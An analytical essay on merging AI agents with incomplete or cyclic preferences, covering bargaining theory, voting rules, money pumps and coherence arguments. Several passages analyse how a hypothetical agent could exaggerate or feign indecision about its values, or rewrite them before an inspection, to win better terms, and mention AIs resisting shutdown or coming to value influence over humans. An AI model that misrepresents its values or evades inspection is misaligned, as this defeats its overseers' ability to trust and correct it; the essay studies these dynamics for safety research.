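|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3 | 0 | y, by 4 to 3 |
| Averaged | 3 | 1 | w and y tie at 4 |
| Optimistic | 3 | 2 | w, by 5 to 4 |
| Modified count | 1 | 0 | w, by 4 to 3 |

A complete ballot puts its favourite ahead of the other three candidates by 1, 2 and 3 points, an average of 2. The incomplete ballot puts y ahead of each rival by 3 points under the pessimistic rule, 2 under the averaged rule and 1 under the other two. So an incomplete ballot can give a voter more influence than a complete one, the same amount or less, depending on the rule. Terzopoulou and Endriss also give an example in which the same ballots produce a different set of winners under each of the three rules they compare.

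The reason a voter left candidates unranked can matter too. One scoring method gives a candidate a point for each other candidate that the voter considers it at least as good as. If the second voter is indifferent between w, x and z, each of them gets 2 points and y leads by 1. If the voter can't compare them, w, x and z get no points and y leads by 3. Under this method, a negotiator who recorded the voter's gaps as ties would cut y's lead by two thirds.

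Another approach gives each voter a weight that depends on how many pairs of options they compare. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, show that two reasonable requirements lead to different weights. A limited form of majority rule requires every voter to have the same weight. If instead the result must not change when voters with compatible preferences make a pact before the election, a voter's weight must be inversely proportional to the number of pairs they compare.

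An example with two voters shows the idea behind the second requirement. One reports only that x is better than y, and the other reports only that z is better than w. If they agree to report both preferences, two people now support each comparison instead of one. To keep the result the same, each voter must count half as much.

Under this rule, a party that compares only one pair of options has three times as much weight on that pair as a party that ranks three options and so compares three pairs. The rule would favour the party with gaps, at least on the questions it has a view about. So if a merger gives the coherent party an advantage, it is because someone chose a rule that does so.

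### Do simple values have an advantage?

Wei Dai suggested, in an online discussion about whether AIs would coordinate better than humans, that AIs with simpler values, such as paperclip maximizers, have an advantage both in acquiring stable, explicit values and in merging. He thought self-improving AIs were likely to end up with a utility function or something similar, because explicit values are harder to manipulate, less likely to drift and easier to coordinate around. AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor, and he expected simple values to help there too.

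The first part of the claim is plausible. An agent that wants only paperclips doesn't need an exchange rate between paperclips and anything else. An agent that values ten separate goods needs nine exchange rates, and more if some of the goods matter only in combination, as happiness and variety did in Dai's other example. Each is another place where its preferences might have a gap or contradict one another.

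Simple values aren't always coherent, though. Beta values only two things, and its preferences still have gaps. Even a paperclip maximizer must decide how to compare a guaranteed million paperclips with a small chance of a trillion, and whether bent ones count. An agent with very complicated values, on the other hand, could have a precise utility function.

Simple values could make a merger quicker and easier, because a partner would have less to check and the parties would have fewer details to negotiate. This could matter if there are many AIs. Suppose several with simple values merge while Beta is still working out how to compare forests with cities. Their successor may be more likely to win a war against Beta than its members were separately. Beta would then have to accept a smaller merging weight.

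But a party that is easier to merge with doesn't necessarily get better terms. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a gardening AI each control 1 unit of matter. The paperclip maximizer gets 1 unit of utility from every unit of matter. The gardening AI gets the same from its first unit, but only a tenth as much per unit after that, and nothing beyond 1.5 units. The negotiator rescales each party's utility so that 0 is what it has now and 1 is the most it could get.

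The gardening AI could gain only 0.05 units of utility, so this rule multiplies its utilities by 20. The paperclip maximizer could gain 1, so its utilities stay the same size. With equal merging weights, the successor uses 1.5 units of matter for gardens and 0.5 for paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has simpler values, but it loses half of what it started with, so it should reject the deal. If 0 instead represented having no matter, the successor would use 1 unit for each, the same amount each agent started with.

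## Who chooses the resolution, and can the choice be exploited?

Beta's preferences allow any t from 0.2 to 0.8, so whoever picks t can affect which future the successor brings about. Alpha or Beta could pick it alone, or they could adopt a neutral rule or bargain over it.

If Alpha chooses, it sets t = 0.5. The successor then picks P, and Alpha gets 11 units of utility instead of 4. If Beta chooses, it declares t = 0.2 and gets R, or t = 0.8 and gets Q. Beta prefers both Q and R to P at every t in its range, so even before working out how much forests matter, it has a reason to claim a firmer exchange rate than it has.

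Control over t matters most when the parties have similar power. If we keep their original utilities, Alpha can get P by choosing t = 0.5 if its merging weight is above about 46%. Above about 55%, the successor picks P whatever t is. Between 46% and 55%, the choice of t determines whether Beta gets P, its worst future. Below 46%, it determines only whether Beta gets Q or R.

Moving t from 0.5 to 0.8 raises Beta's preference for its favourite future over P from 6 to 8.4. In that choice, this helps Beta as much as raising its merging weight from 50% to about 58%. Normalizing both parties to the same range would cancel this effect. If the parties agree on weights and then let Beta fill in its own gaps, they leave much of the outcome undecided.

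### Exaggeration in bargaining theory

Economists have studied similar exaggerations, mostly in the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one party's reported utilities by ten doesn't change the outcome, so a party that lies to get a better deal has to misreport the shape of its utility function.

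In an example simplified from *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003), two parties divide a pile of goods. The first party's utility is the square root of its share, and the second party's utility equals its share. If both are honest, the Nash solution maximizes √s × (1 − s), where s is the first party's share, and the first party gets a third. A quarter of the goods already gives it half of its maximum utility, so it gains relatively little from more. If it claims that its utility also equals its share, the formula becomes s × (1 − s) and it gets half.

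The square root makes the first party risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under the Nash solution, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent. The theorem, as restated in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016), assumes that both parties maximize expected utility, that their utility functions are smooth and strictly concave (each extra unit adds less utility than the last), and that the more risk-averse opponent is more averse to every risk.

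*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) applies this to parties who lie about their preferences. Two parties divide a single good, and each knows that the other wants more of it, so they can lie only about the shape of their utility functions. They are not allowed to claim that they like risk. Each party then does best by claiming a straight-line utility function, whatever the other claims, and they split the good equally.

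*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) allows several goods, so parties can also lie about which bundles they prefer, though the utility functions they report must still be increasing and concave. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that no lie is best against every possible opponent in this setting. But Sobel found that lying can lead to the same division as a market in which each party starts with half of everything and trades according to its true preferences. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) reaches a similar result for a rule that adds up normalized utilities. That rule is closer to a merger than the Nash solution is.

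These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Rausser and Simon show that a party can be more averse than another to almost all risks and still be the tougher bargainer, provided it is less averse to risks that include a breakdown in talks or a comparably bad deal. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) replaces expected utility with a theory in which people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities. Under that theory, when both parties are risk-averse, how risk-averse each one is doesn't affect the outcome. If both like risk, a party gains by becoming more risk-averse.

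Gómez drops the ban on claiming to like risk, and sees no reason why a liar would respect it without an arbitrator to enforce it. In his example, the first party could then get anywhere from a quarter to a half of the goods. A party that can commit first has an advantage, and if both claim too much, they may fail to agree.

In all these models, each party has a true utility function and lies by reporting a different one. Beta has no single true function, but the comparison helps show why its gap is useful. In Gómez's example, the first party has room to exaggerate under the ban, but the second doesn't because its function is already a straight line. Similarly, Beta can choose anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, while Alpha's function is fixed, and Alpha can't exaggerate it if Beta can check.

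### What could an inspection find?

Alpha might let Beta choose t on condition that Alpha can inspect Beta's internals, which would catch some lies. Suppose Alpha's merging weight is 56%, so the successor picks P at every t in Beta's range. Beta could still get Q by claiming t = 0.9. But a forest would then be worth nine cities, and the successor would refuse to give up a forest for five cities. Beta wants to make that trade, so an inspector who found this preference would know that 0.9 was false.

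An inspector couldn't refute a claim of 0.8 in the same way, because the claim contradicts nothing. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) point out that people may be "intrinsically indecisive". Beta is indecisive in this way, so even a perfect inspection would reveal only a range. The inspector could expose Beta if it claimed to have used 0.8 all along, but Beta can say instead that it is choosing 0.8 now.

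Beta could also adopt t = 0.8 before the inspection. The LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can modify itself to make them more complete. A later inspector would then find a real exchange rate of 0.8 that Beta would act on in every decision. A commenter on the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* similarly worries that agents may have an incentive to change their preferences before they bargain.

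Beta has the best claim to settle its own values, but also the strongest motive to exaggerate them. To guard against exaggeration, Alpha could ask for records of when and why Beta settled on 0.8, or insist on merging with Beta as it was at some earlier date. But using the earlier version would also discard any honest thinking Beta had done since.

A better safeguard might be to make Beta choose t before it knows what Alpha wants or which futures will be available. Suppose P and Q turn out to be the only options. Beta then gets Q if it declared 0.8, but P if it declared 0.2. If Beta can't tell which exaggeration would help, it has more reason to choose the t it finds most convincing. This works only if Beta can't predict the options, and a superintelligence might be able to.

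### Neutral rules and joint negotiation

The parties could instead agree on a rule for choosing t, but they would still have to agree on which rule to use. The midpoint of Beta's range leads to P, Q or R, depending on how we describe the range. Choosing t at random has the same problem. If every t from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely, the successor picks P about 42% of the time. If every exchange rate from 0.25 to 4 cities per forest is equally likely, it picks P about 28% of the time, so Alpha would argue for the first lottery and Beta for the second.

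Beta could also lie about its range. If the rule takes the midpoint and Beta claims a range of 0.46 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.63 and the successor picks Q. An inspection would be more useful here, because Beta has an actual range to compare with its claim.

Liars can exploit other bargaining systems too. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, reports an argument that, under a few assumptions, this is true in some situations of any system that leaves no mutual gain unused. *Lying in negotiations*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the only systems immune to lying are variants of a random dictatorship. In its simplest form, the parties toss a coin and the winner decides everything. Nobody gains by lying, because the winner gets exactly what it asks for. But the parties wanted to merge so that they could gain from compromise, and this method gives up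 much of that gain. (They could avoid choosing t beforehand with a merger that keeps the gaps, such as those that Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*.)

If Alpha and Beta negotiate over t directly, they are really negotiating over P, Q and R. The result will probably reflect their bargaining power more than the value of forests and cities.

Beta's flexibility may put it at a disadvantage in these talks. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because a sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had one, the opponent could demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Alpha is like the driver without a steering wheel, because its utility function is already fixed.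 Beta can accept any t from 0.2 to 0.8, so Alpha can demand that Beta give way.

Beta could respond by fixing t at 0.8 before the talks begin. But Alpha could also commit in advance to rejecting everything except P. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* describes how each side wants to commit to a demand before it learns the other's, because waiting means losing the chance to influence the bargain. If both commit to incompatible demands, they may fight the war that the merger was supposed to prevent.

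Settling t and the merging weights in a single agreement would be safer. If Beta insisted on t = 0.8, Alpha could ask for more weight in return. A weight of about 55% for Alpha would cancel Beta's advantage in the choice between P and Q, but it would also affect every other choice the successor made.

### The power to refuse

So far, Beta has had a reason to look firmer than it is. But if the parties need each other's consent to change anything, Beta can gain from being undecided. Suppose the status quo is D, and they can agree to move to T, Q or R, but not P.

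| Future | Alpha's utility | Forests | Cities | Beta at t = 0.2 | Beta at t = 0.5 | Beta at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| R | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 |

If someone completes Beta's preferences at t = 0.5, Beta accepts T because 3.5 is more than 3. With equal merging weights, the successor scores T at 6.25, Q and R at 5 each, and D at 3, so it picks T.

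An incomplete Beta could instead accept only changes that are improvements at every t from 0.2 to 0.8. It would then reject T, which is worth only 2 at t = 0.2, but accept Q or R, which are worth at least 3.6 at every t in that range. Alpha also prefers Q and R to D, so if Beta keeps rejecting T, Alpha does better by accepting Q or R than by staying at D.

Any deal that passes Beta's test at every t also passes at whichever t someone chooses, but the reverse isn't true. So completion can add to the deals Beta will accept but never remove any. Here, completion means Beta can no longer veto T.

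Alpha could also keep T and improve Beta's terms. Beta would accept T with a little over 1.25 extra cities, because its score at t = 0.2 would then be above 3. If Alpha lost 1 unit of utility for each extra city, it would still get about 7.75, far more than from Q or R. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, similarly found that a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will agree to a gamble that might leave it worse off than having no deal. Beta treats a loss at any t much as a very cautious party treats a possible loss, even though Beta isn't facing a gamble.

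Beta loses this power only if it becomes coherent before it decides whether to merge. If its preferences are still incomplete when it reads the contract, it can apply the same test to the merger as a whole. At equal weights, the successor picks R if t is below about 0.31 and T otherwise, so Beta would sign only if the contract set t below that threshold. Declaring t = 0.8, which helped Beta avoid P earlier, would now lead to T.

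This also limits what Alpha could do in the original example. If Beta could stay at D, it would reject any merger that led to P, which is worth 0 to it at every t. Setting t = 0.5 helps Alpha only if Beta can't refuse, if refusing would lead to something worse, or if Beta signs before it knows what the successor will do.

### What the veto costs

If T is the only offer, Beta's refusal leaves Alpha with 3 units of utility instead of 9. Beta doesn't see refusing as a gain, because it doesn't rank D above T. The veto is a policy that Beta adds to its preferences, and Beta could accept T without contradicting any of them.

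The policy can also hurt Beta. Beta refuses to move from D to T, which would give it three more forests and two fewer cities. If it then gets a separate offer of three more cities for one forest, it refuses that too, because its score would fall by 0.2 at t = 0.8. Accepting both offers would have given it two more forests and one more city, which is better at every t. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* calls this way of deciding a "myopic veto rule", and agrees that it can lead agents to follow a plan when another available plan is better by their own preferences. If Beta knew that both offers were coming, it could avoid this mistake by considering them together.

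The veto also gives coherent parties a reason to feign indecision. Suppose Beta's t is exactly 0.5, so it would gain 0.5 from T but 3 from Q or R. By claiming a range of 0.2 to 0.8, it can refuse T and hold out for Q or R. Similarly, in the model in Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, each side is unsure about the other, and a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

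Beta's pretence fails if the range it claims is too narrow or too wide. To justify refusing T, Beta must claim a range that extends below 0.4. But if it claims a range from 0 to 1, it must also refuse Q, because it would lose a city, and R, because it would lose a forest. Both parties then stay at D. Alpha could also pretend to be torn between D and each of Q and R, in the hope of getting T. If both parties kept up their pretences, they would again stay at D, although both would have been better off with Q or R.

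An inspector is more likely to expose feigned indecision than to disprove a declared t, because an agent feigning indecision still has an exact exchange rate that the inspector could find. Beta could delete the rate before the inspection, but its indecision would then be real, and it might later have to turn down deals it would once have gladly accepted.

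## Would the agents have become coherent anyway?

A negotiator who fills Beta's gaps or breaks Gamma's cycle could argue that this does no harm, because a capable agent would eventually have done the same to itself. This defence works only if something pushes agents towards having a utility function, and if the agent would have ended up with roughly the function that the merger gives it.

### Pumping Gamma

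The best-known reason to expect such a push is the money pump. Gamma has x. It would give up 1 unit of forest to get z instead, 3 more to swap z for y, and 3 more to swap y for x. A trader who asks for slightly less than each of these amounts can take Gamma from x to z to y and back to x, and collect almost 7 units of forest. Least squares removed the same 7 units from Gamma's preferences as inconsistent.

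This pump works only if Gamma doesn't look ahead. Suppose Gamma knows that all three offers are coming, and that the trader will leave if it refuses one. It would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave it with x. Gamma prefers z to x, so it refuses the second offer and keeps z, having paid only once.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a higher standard. The agent has to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The following sequence does this to Gamma:

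1. Gamma can pay 1 unit of forest and take x, or continue.
2. It can take y, or continue.
3. It can take x or z for free.

Gamma reasons backwards from the last step, where it would take z. The second step is therefore a choice between y and z, and it would take y. That makes the first step a choice between y and x with a fee of 1. Gamma prefers x to y by 3, so it pays the fee, even though x was available for free at the last step.

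Reversing any one of Gamma's three preferences stops the pump:

| Gamma reverses | New ranking | What it gets, for free |
|---|---|---|
| z over x | x, y, z | x |
| x over y | y, z, x | y |
| y over z | z, x, y | z |

So the pump gives Gamma a reason to change but doesn't favor any particular change. Gamma could even keep its cyclic preferences and adopt a policy of never paying for something it can have for free. It would then have to pick a plan and stick to it, and every plan requires it to act against a preference at some step. For example, to get x for free, it must turn down z at the end.

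### Does Gamma have a reason to change?

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asks whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. We see that the agent paid to end up where it started, but the agent saw each trade as an improvement. Why should it change its preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements?

Grace imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. This person can go from $2 to an apple to $1 without making a trade they mind, and similar steps can take them almost anywhere. If they value everything equally, they can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace allows that the damage might be limited to one region of a person's preferences. She also thinks people tend to become more coherent over time, and would like an explanation that also applies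 to alien minds.

The pump adds another preference to Gamma's conflict. Gamma prefers x and 7 units of forest to x alone, but following its other three preferences in turn takes it from the first to the second. It isn't obvious that the new preference should take priority. Gamma might decide that it should, because it could have used the forest for something else it wants, but that would be a further judgement about its own values.

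The pressure to become coherent could instead come from outside the agent. Agents that keep losing forest will have less power than agents that don't, and a designer might train an agent to avoid such losses whatever the agent thinks of them. This explains why we might meet few agents that can be pumped. But all three repairs prevent the loss, so selection against being pumped doesn't favour any one of them over the others.

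Selection might also leave agents far from having a utility function. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a LessWrong post, doubts that intelligent systems naturally become maximizers of one fixed utility function, and points out that humans and other animals haven't. One commenter expects agents to fix the contradictions that matter to them at the time, but not to want to become maximizers in everything they do, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. Another replies that such agents could still build maximizers without changing themselves. The parties to a value handshake do roughly this.

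### A committee of two

Gaps in an agent's preferences put less pressure on it to become coherent than cycles do. Consider again the person torn between a job in a mountain village and one in the capital. In what philosophers call a single-sweetening case, she has the village job and can swap it for the city job, then swap that for the village job with an extra hundred pounds a year. If she moves only when she prefers the new job, she stays where she is and misses the raise. In a single-souring case, she starts with the better-paid village job and can move to the city, then back to the village without the raise. If she accepts every swap she has no preference about, she loses a hundred pounds a year. Her preferences allow both mistakes but don't force her to make either.

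John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps still give an agent a reason to complete its preferences. They treat the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto (much like the sets of functions that represented Beta). Their committee is the two of them choosing a pizza:

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
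| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can end up keeping mushroom even when they could have reached pepperoni by swapping to anchovy first.

They can avoid this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

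This may be a bad deal for David if he expects to lose more anchovy pizzas than he gains. Suppose, to simplify their example, that the two start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time, and get one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, pepperoni if they have anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, David loses an anchovy pizza four times as often as he gains one. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. John always gives up his veto, and a random number decides whether David does:

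| Chance that David gives up his veto | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 12.5% | 1.2 | 2.9 |

At 25%, they still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but the other 20% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any three options where the agent prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. The agent can always add the preference "C over A" with one probability and "B over C" with another, choosing the probabilities so that C turns up exactly as often as before and some of A's probability moves to B. As long as any such trio exists, the agent can improve its prospects by completing its preferences further. Once there are none, we can treat the remaining gaps as ties, sort the options into levels and number the levels,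 which gives the agent a utility function.

The pizza contract never leaves the two with a pizza that both prefer to the one they started with. They swap mushroom for anchovy, which John dislikes, or anchovy for pepperoni, which David dislikes. The contract improves only their overall odds. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that a rational agent must prefer a gamble that offers better odds of this kind. The rival principle permits an agent to keep its old gamble if that gamble is certain not to give it something worse, so an agent that followed this principle could refuse the contract.

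### Which completion?

Even if we accept all this, many contracts are possible. In the pizza example, both members gain from any probability between 12.5% and 50%, but John wants it near the top of that range and David near the bottom. Wentworth and Lorell say that they haven't established which completion the agent will reach, and that "all we have left is a bargaining problem". When a reader objected that their random contract still misses some gains, the reply was that it only had to prove that an improvement exists. The agent might complete its preferences in some other way that is even better.

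For Beta, the bargaining problem is choosing t. We can treat Beta as a committee of two members, one with t = 0.2 and the other with t = 0.8. A weighted sum of their utility functions gives a t between the two, and equal weights give 0.5. Making Beta coherent is therefore a small internal merger, and someone has to set the weights for it too.

The members' best deal also depends on what they expect to happen. A compromise at t = 0.5 might suit them both if they expect Beta to make its own choices between forests and cities. But if they expect Beta to merge with Alpha on equal terms, t = 0.5 leads to P, which is worth nothing to either. They would do better to toss a coin between t = 0.2 and t = 0.8. The successor would then choose R or Q, and each member could expect 0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 6. So a negotiator who sets t = 0.5 because Beta would have settled there on its own imposes a compromise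 that both members would reject if they knew about the merger.

Wentworth and Lorell's construction also gives only a ranking, which isn't enough to determine what the successor will do. An agent could complete its ranking because it was missing trades, without settling how strong its preferences are.

### Can an agent keep its gaps?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley doubts that agents face this pressure at all. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no theorem, including those often cited, shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. He hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AIs that don't resist being shut down, so he would like agents' preferences to stay incomplete.

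Thornley replies that the pizza argument considers only one way of deciding, the short-sighted veto that also made Beta miss a good pair of trades. He proposes the Caprice Rule instead, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another is at least as good according to every member and better according to at least one, then picks freely among the rest. The person with the village job would see that two swaps lead to the same job with a raise, so she wouldn't keep her current job. She might stop at the city job or go on to the better-paid village one. She avoids the mistake and still has no preference between village and city.

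He also argues that the loss gives an agent no reason to change, whether or not it can see the later trades. If it can see them, it can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule, and if it can't, it doesn't know what it missed. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this. They note that their committee is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs the contract, and suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process might produce the contract instead. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but replies that something outside the agent would then be completing its preferences, and that a designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences could try to train one.

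Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will get. In the pizza example, the two accept anchovy without knowing whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. He suspected that small, fully mapped examples make the Caprice Rule look better than it would in a world full of unexpected trades. Thornley responded that the agent can treat an uncertain later offer as part of a gamble and compare gambles. It takes the one it prefers, and if it can't rank them, neither choice is a mistake.

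Petersen formalised this defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), adapting a rule called Strong Maximality from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Petersen's version, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan has previously beaten. For example, an agent that has left the better-paid village job for the city never goes back to the village for less money. Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016) proposes another rule for agents with incomplete preferences, which uses all the coherent completions at once and resists a weak kind of money pump.

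Petersen proves that an agent that plans this way, working backwards, never has to accept a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Its preferences can be incomplete, but they must satisfy Suzumura's condition that no cycle contains a strict preference, so the result applies to Beta but not to Gamma.

An agent that follows the rule might still end up with complete preferences by accident, as its past choices rule out more and more of its options. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off for the water. An agent's preferences can become more complete when it meets options it had never thought of, but Petersen shows that this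 doesn't happen without new options, and that there are always some sets of options the agent never ranks.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". On this view, an agent that picks a complete plan at the start has already completed its preferences. In a related discussion, Wentworth asked whether gaps in the agent's preferences would still show in its behaviour, which is what matters for an AI that must not use resources to prevent its own shutdown. Petersen answered that behaviour reveals less than people assume, since choosing hay today is compatible with choosing water tomorrow.

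This dispute matters less for a merger than for shutdown. Even if the commenter is right that Beta's first plan commits it to acting as if t were 0.7, Beta could have picked a plan that fits t = 0.3. Beta's values allowed both plans, whether or not its commitment to one is called a completed preference.

Thornley also concedes that an agent may not resist when someone fills the gaps in its preferences, because the new preferences won't make it choose anything it now considers worse. He regards this as a serious limitation of his proposal, but it seems to help the negotiator. However, an agent that wouldn't resist t = 0.7 wouldn't resist t = 0.3 either, and it has no plan to adopt either value.

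### Simpler values, or a lasting coalition

An agent might also become more coherent even without suffering trading losses, by coming to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes this process in *Value systematization*. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives answers where they conflict.

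The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's word for keeping the values it already has. Utilitarians care more about simplicity, so they accept conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo expects several features of machine learning to favour simplicity, including the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. Other features favour conservatism, such as the small steps in which training changes a network.

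The same value can develop in different directions. Ngo imagines an AI that values appearing trustworthy. It might come to want influence over humans if it also values emotional connections with people, or high reward from its training process if it also values obedience. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to want what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Values can also become narrower. An AI that learned to acquire resources, and was then trained only where money was the one resource, might end up wanting only money.

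Beta could likewise come to see forests and cities as two kinds of home for living things. If it counts beetles, t might rise to 0.95, well above its present range of 0.2 to 0.8. Or Beta might decide that forests and cities matter as places people love, which might put t at 0.3. It might also start to care about oceans. A negotiator who keeps t within the present range preserves Beta's present rankings, but Beta might not have kept those rankings if it had developed on its own.

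Ngo doesn't think agents will always systematize their values very far. He notes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and that AIs may systematize less than people do. One reader questioned whether agents have to give up their old values at all. Someone who cares about two friends might work to improve the whole economy for their sake, without starting to love everyone in it. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers a reason agents might resist systematization. They usually want to protect their current goals, because changing them would make those goals harder to achieve.

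In 2025 Ngo developed this into a broader account in which an agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete. He rejects the standard assumption that a competent coalition must maximize a weighted sum. Maximizing such a sum can give everything to one member, as with paperclips and thumbtacks. The members might prefer to commit to a procedure that rewards honesty, such as letting one cut a cake and the other choose. They could also vote, or take charge of different decisions.

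A critic replied that two agents who merge should want a Pareto-optimal deal, and that maximizing a weighted sum of their utility functions, with a coin toss where necessary, can reach any such deal. Ngo answered that this assumes the agents can build whatever they like and trust it. In practice, he argued, each may want to keep some power of its own, even if that is less efficient. If he is right, an agent could become very capable and still have no single utility function.

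### Are AI models becoming more coherent?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked large language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. They found that such a function fit the choices of more capable models better.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes that they used a Thurstonian model. This gives each outcome an average utility μ and a random spread σ, and in its usual form predicts that the chance of choosing x over y is

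Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap into a probability, with 50% for a gap of zero. The larger the model under test, the better its choices fitted.

However, a good fit doesn't rule out gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose Beta took this test and tossed a coin whenever it had no preference. It would always choose Q with an extra unit of forest over the original Q, but it would choose R over either of them half the time. A Thurstonian model can reproduce these choices by giving R an enormous spread. Beta would then seem to have a utility function with some noise, even though it has a stable gap.

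More recent measurements confirm the good fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models on four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. Size made little difference in this group, with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaging 93.6% and the best model 95.6%. As the title indicates, though, preferences that a model states consistently can fail to motivate it in other tasks.

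*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of coherence, because coherent values should also carry over to new cases. To take an invented example, a model that would accept a serious injury to save a village should also accept a mild one. The researchers therefore varied the statements they showed the models, and found the models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to affect its coherence more than its size did.

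There is decent evidence that more capable models give more consistent answers, and weaker evidence that one set of values guides what they do. If reasoning matters more than size, a negotiator has a reason to let an agent think before fixing its values, since the agent may settle some of the conflicts among them itself. But a high consistency score doesn't show whether the agent settled those conflicts the way someone else would have.

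### The merger as a source of pressure

Some of the pressure to become coherent may come from mergers themselves. In a reply to Ngo, Wei Dai argued that if utility maximizers can merge easily, other agents have a reason to turn themselves into utility maximizers. They may want to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. Dai worried that they will make this change before they understand what their utility functions should be. Ngo was more hopeful, arguing that few agents want much simpler goals at any given time, so they have a strong incentive to agree not to compete in this way.

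If Dai is right, a negotiator can't defend the procedure by saying that Beta would have become coherent anyway. Beta might be hurrying to pick a t only because the others are about to merge without it.

The person torn between the village and the city would also have taken one of the jobs eventually, but that doesn't entitle the village employer to sign the contract for her. To defend a particular t, the negotiator would have to show, at least roughly, what Beta would have come to value.

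## Is the coherent version still what the agent values?

Suppose a negotiator has given Beta and Gamma a utility function each. We could use at least four tests to find out whether these functions still represent what the two agents value:

- Ranking test: the function reverses none of the preferences the agent had.
- Choice test: the agent makes the same choices as before.
- Endorsement test: the agent accepts the function as its own after thinking it over.
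- Arbitrariness test: the function would have been the same if arbitrary details of the process, such as the units of measurement or the order of the questions, had been different.

By definition, a completion passes the ranking test and a repair fails it. Completions and repairs both tend to fail the arbitrariness test. Beta's midpoint depends on how we describe its range, and if Gamma's three preferences are equally strong, a coin toss can decide which option comes first. The results of the other two tests are less obvious.

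### The same rankings, different choices

After a completion at t = 0.5, Beta never picks R over the improved Q, which has an extra unit of forest. If Beta had previously made this choice by tossing a coin, it would have picked R about half the time. The completion has therefore changed about half of these choices while preserving all of Beta's rankings.

Now suppose Gamma chooses between x and y 50 times and between y and z 50 times, but never has to choose between z and x. If the negotiator repairs Gamma's preferences to the ranking x, y, z, Gamma makes the same hundred choices as before. The repair passes the choice test here, although it reversed Gamma's preference between z and x.

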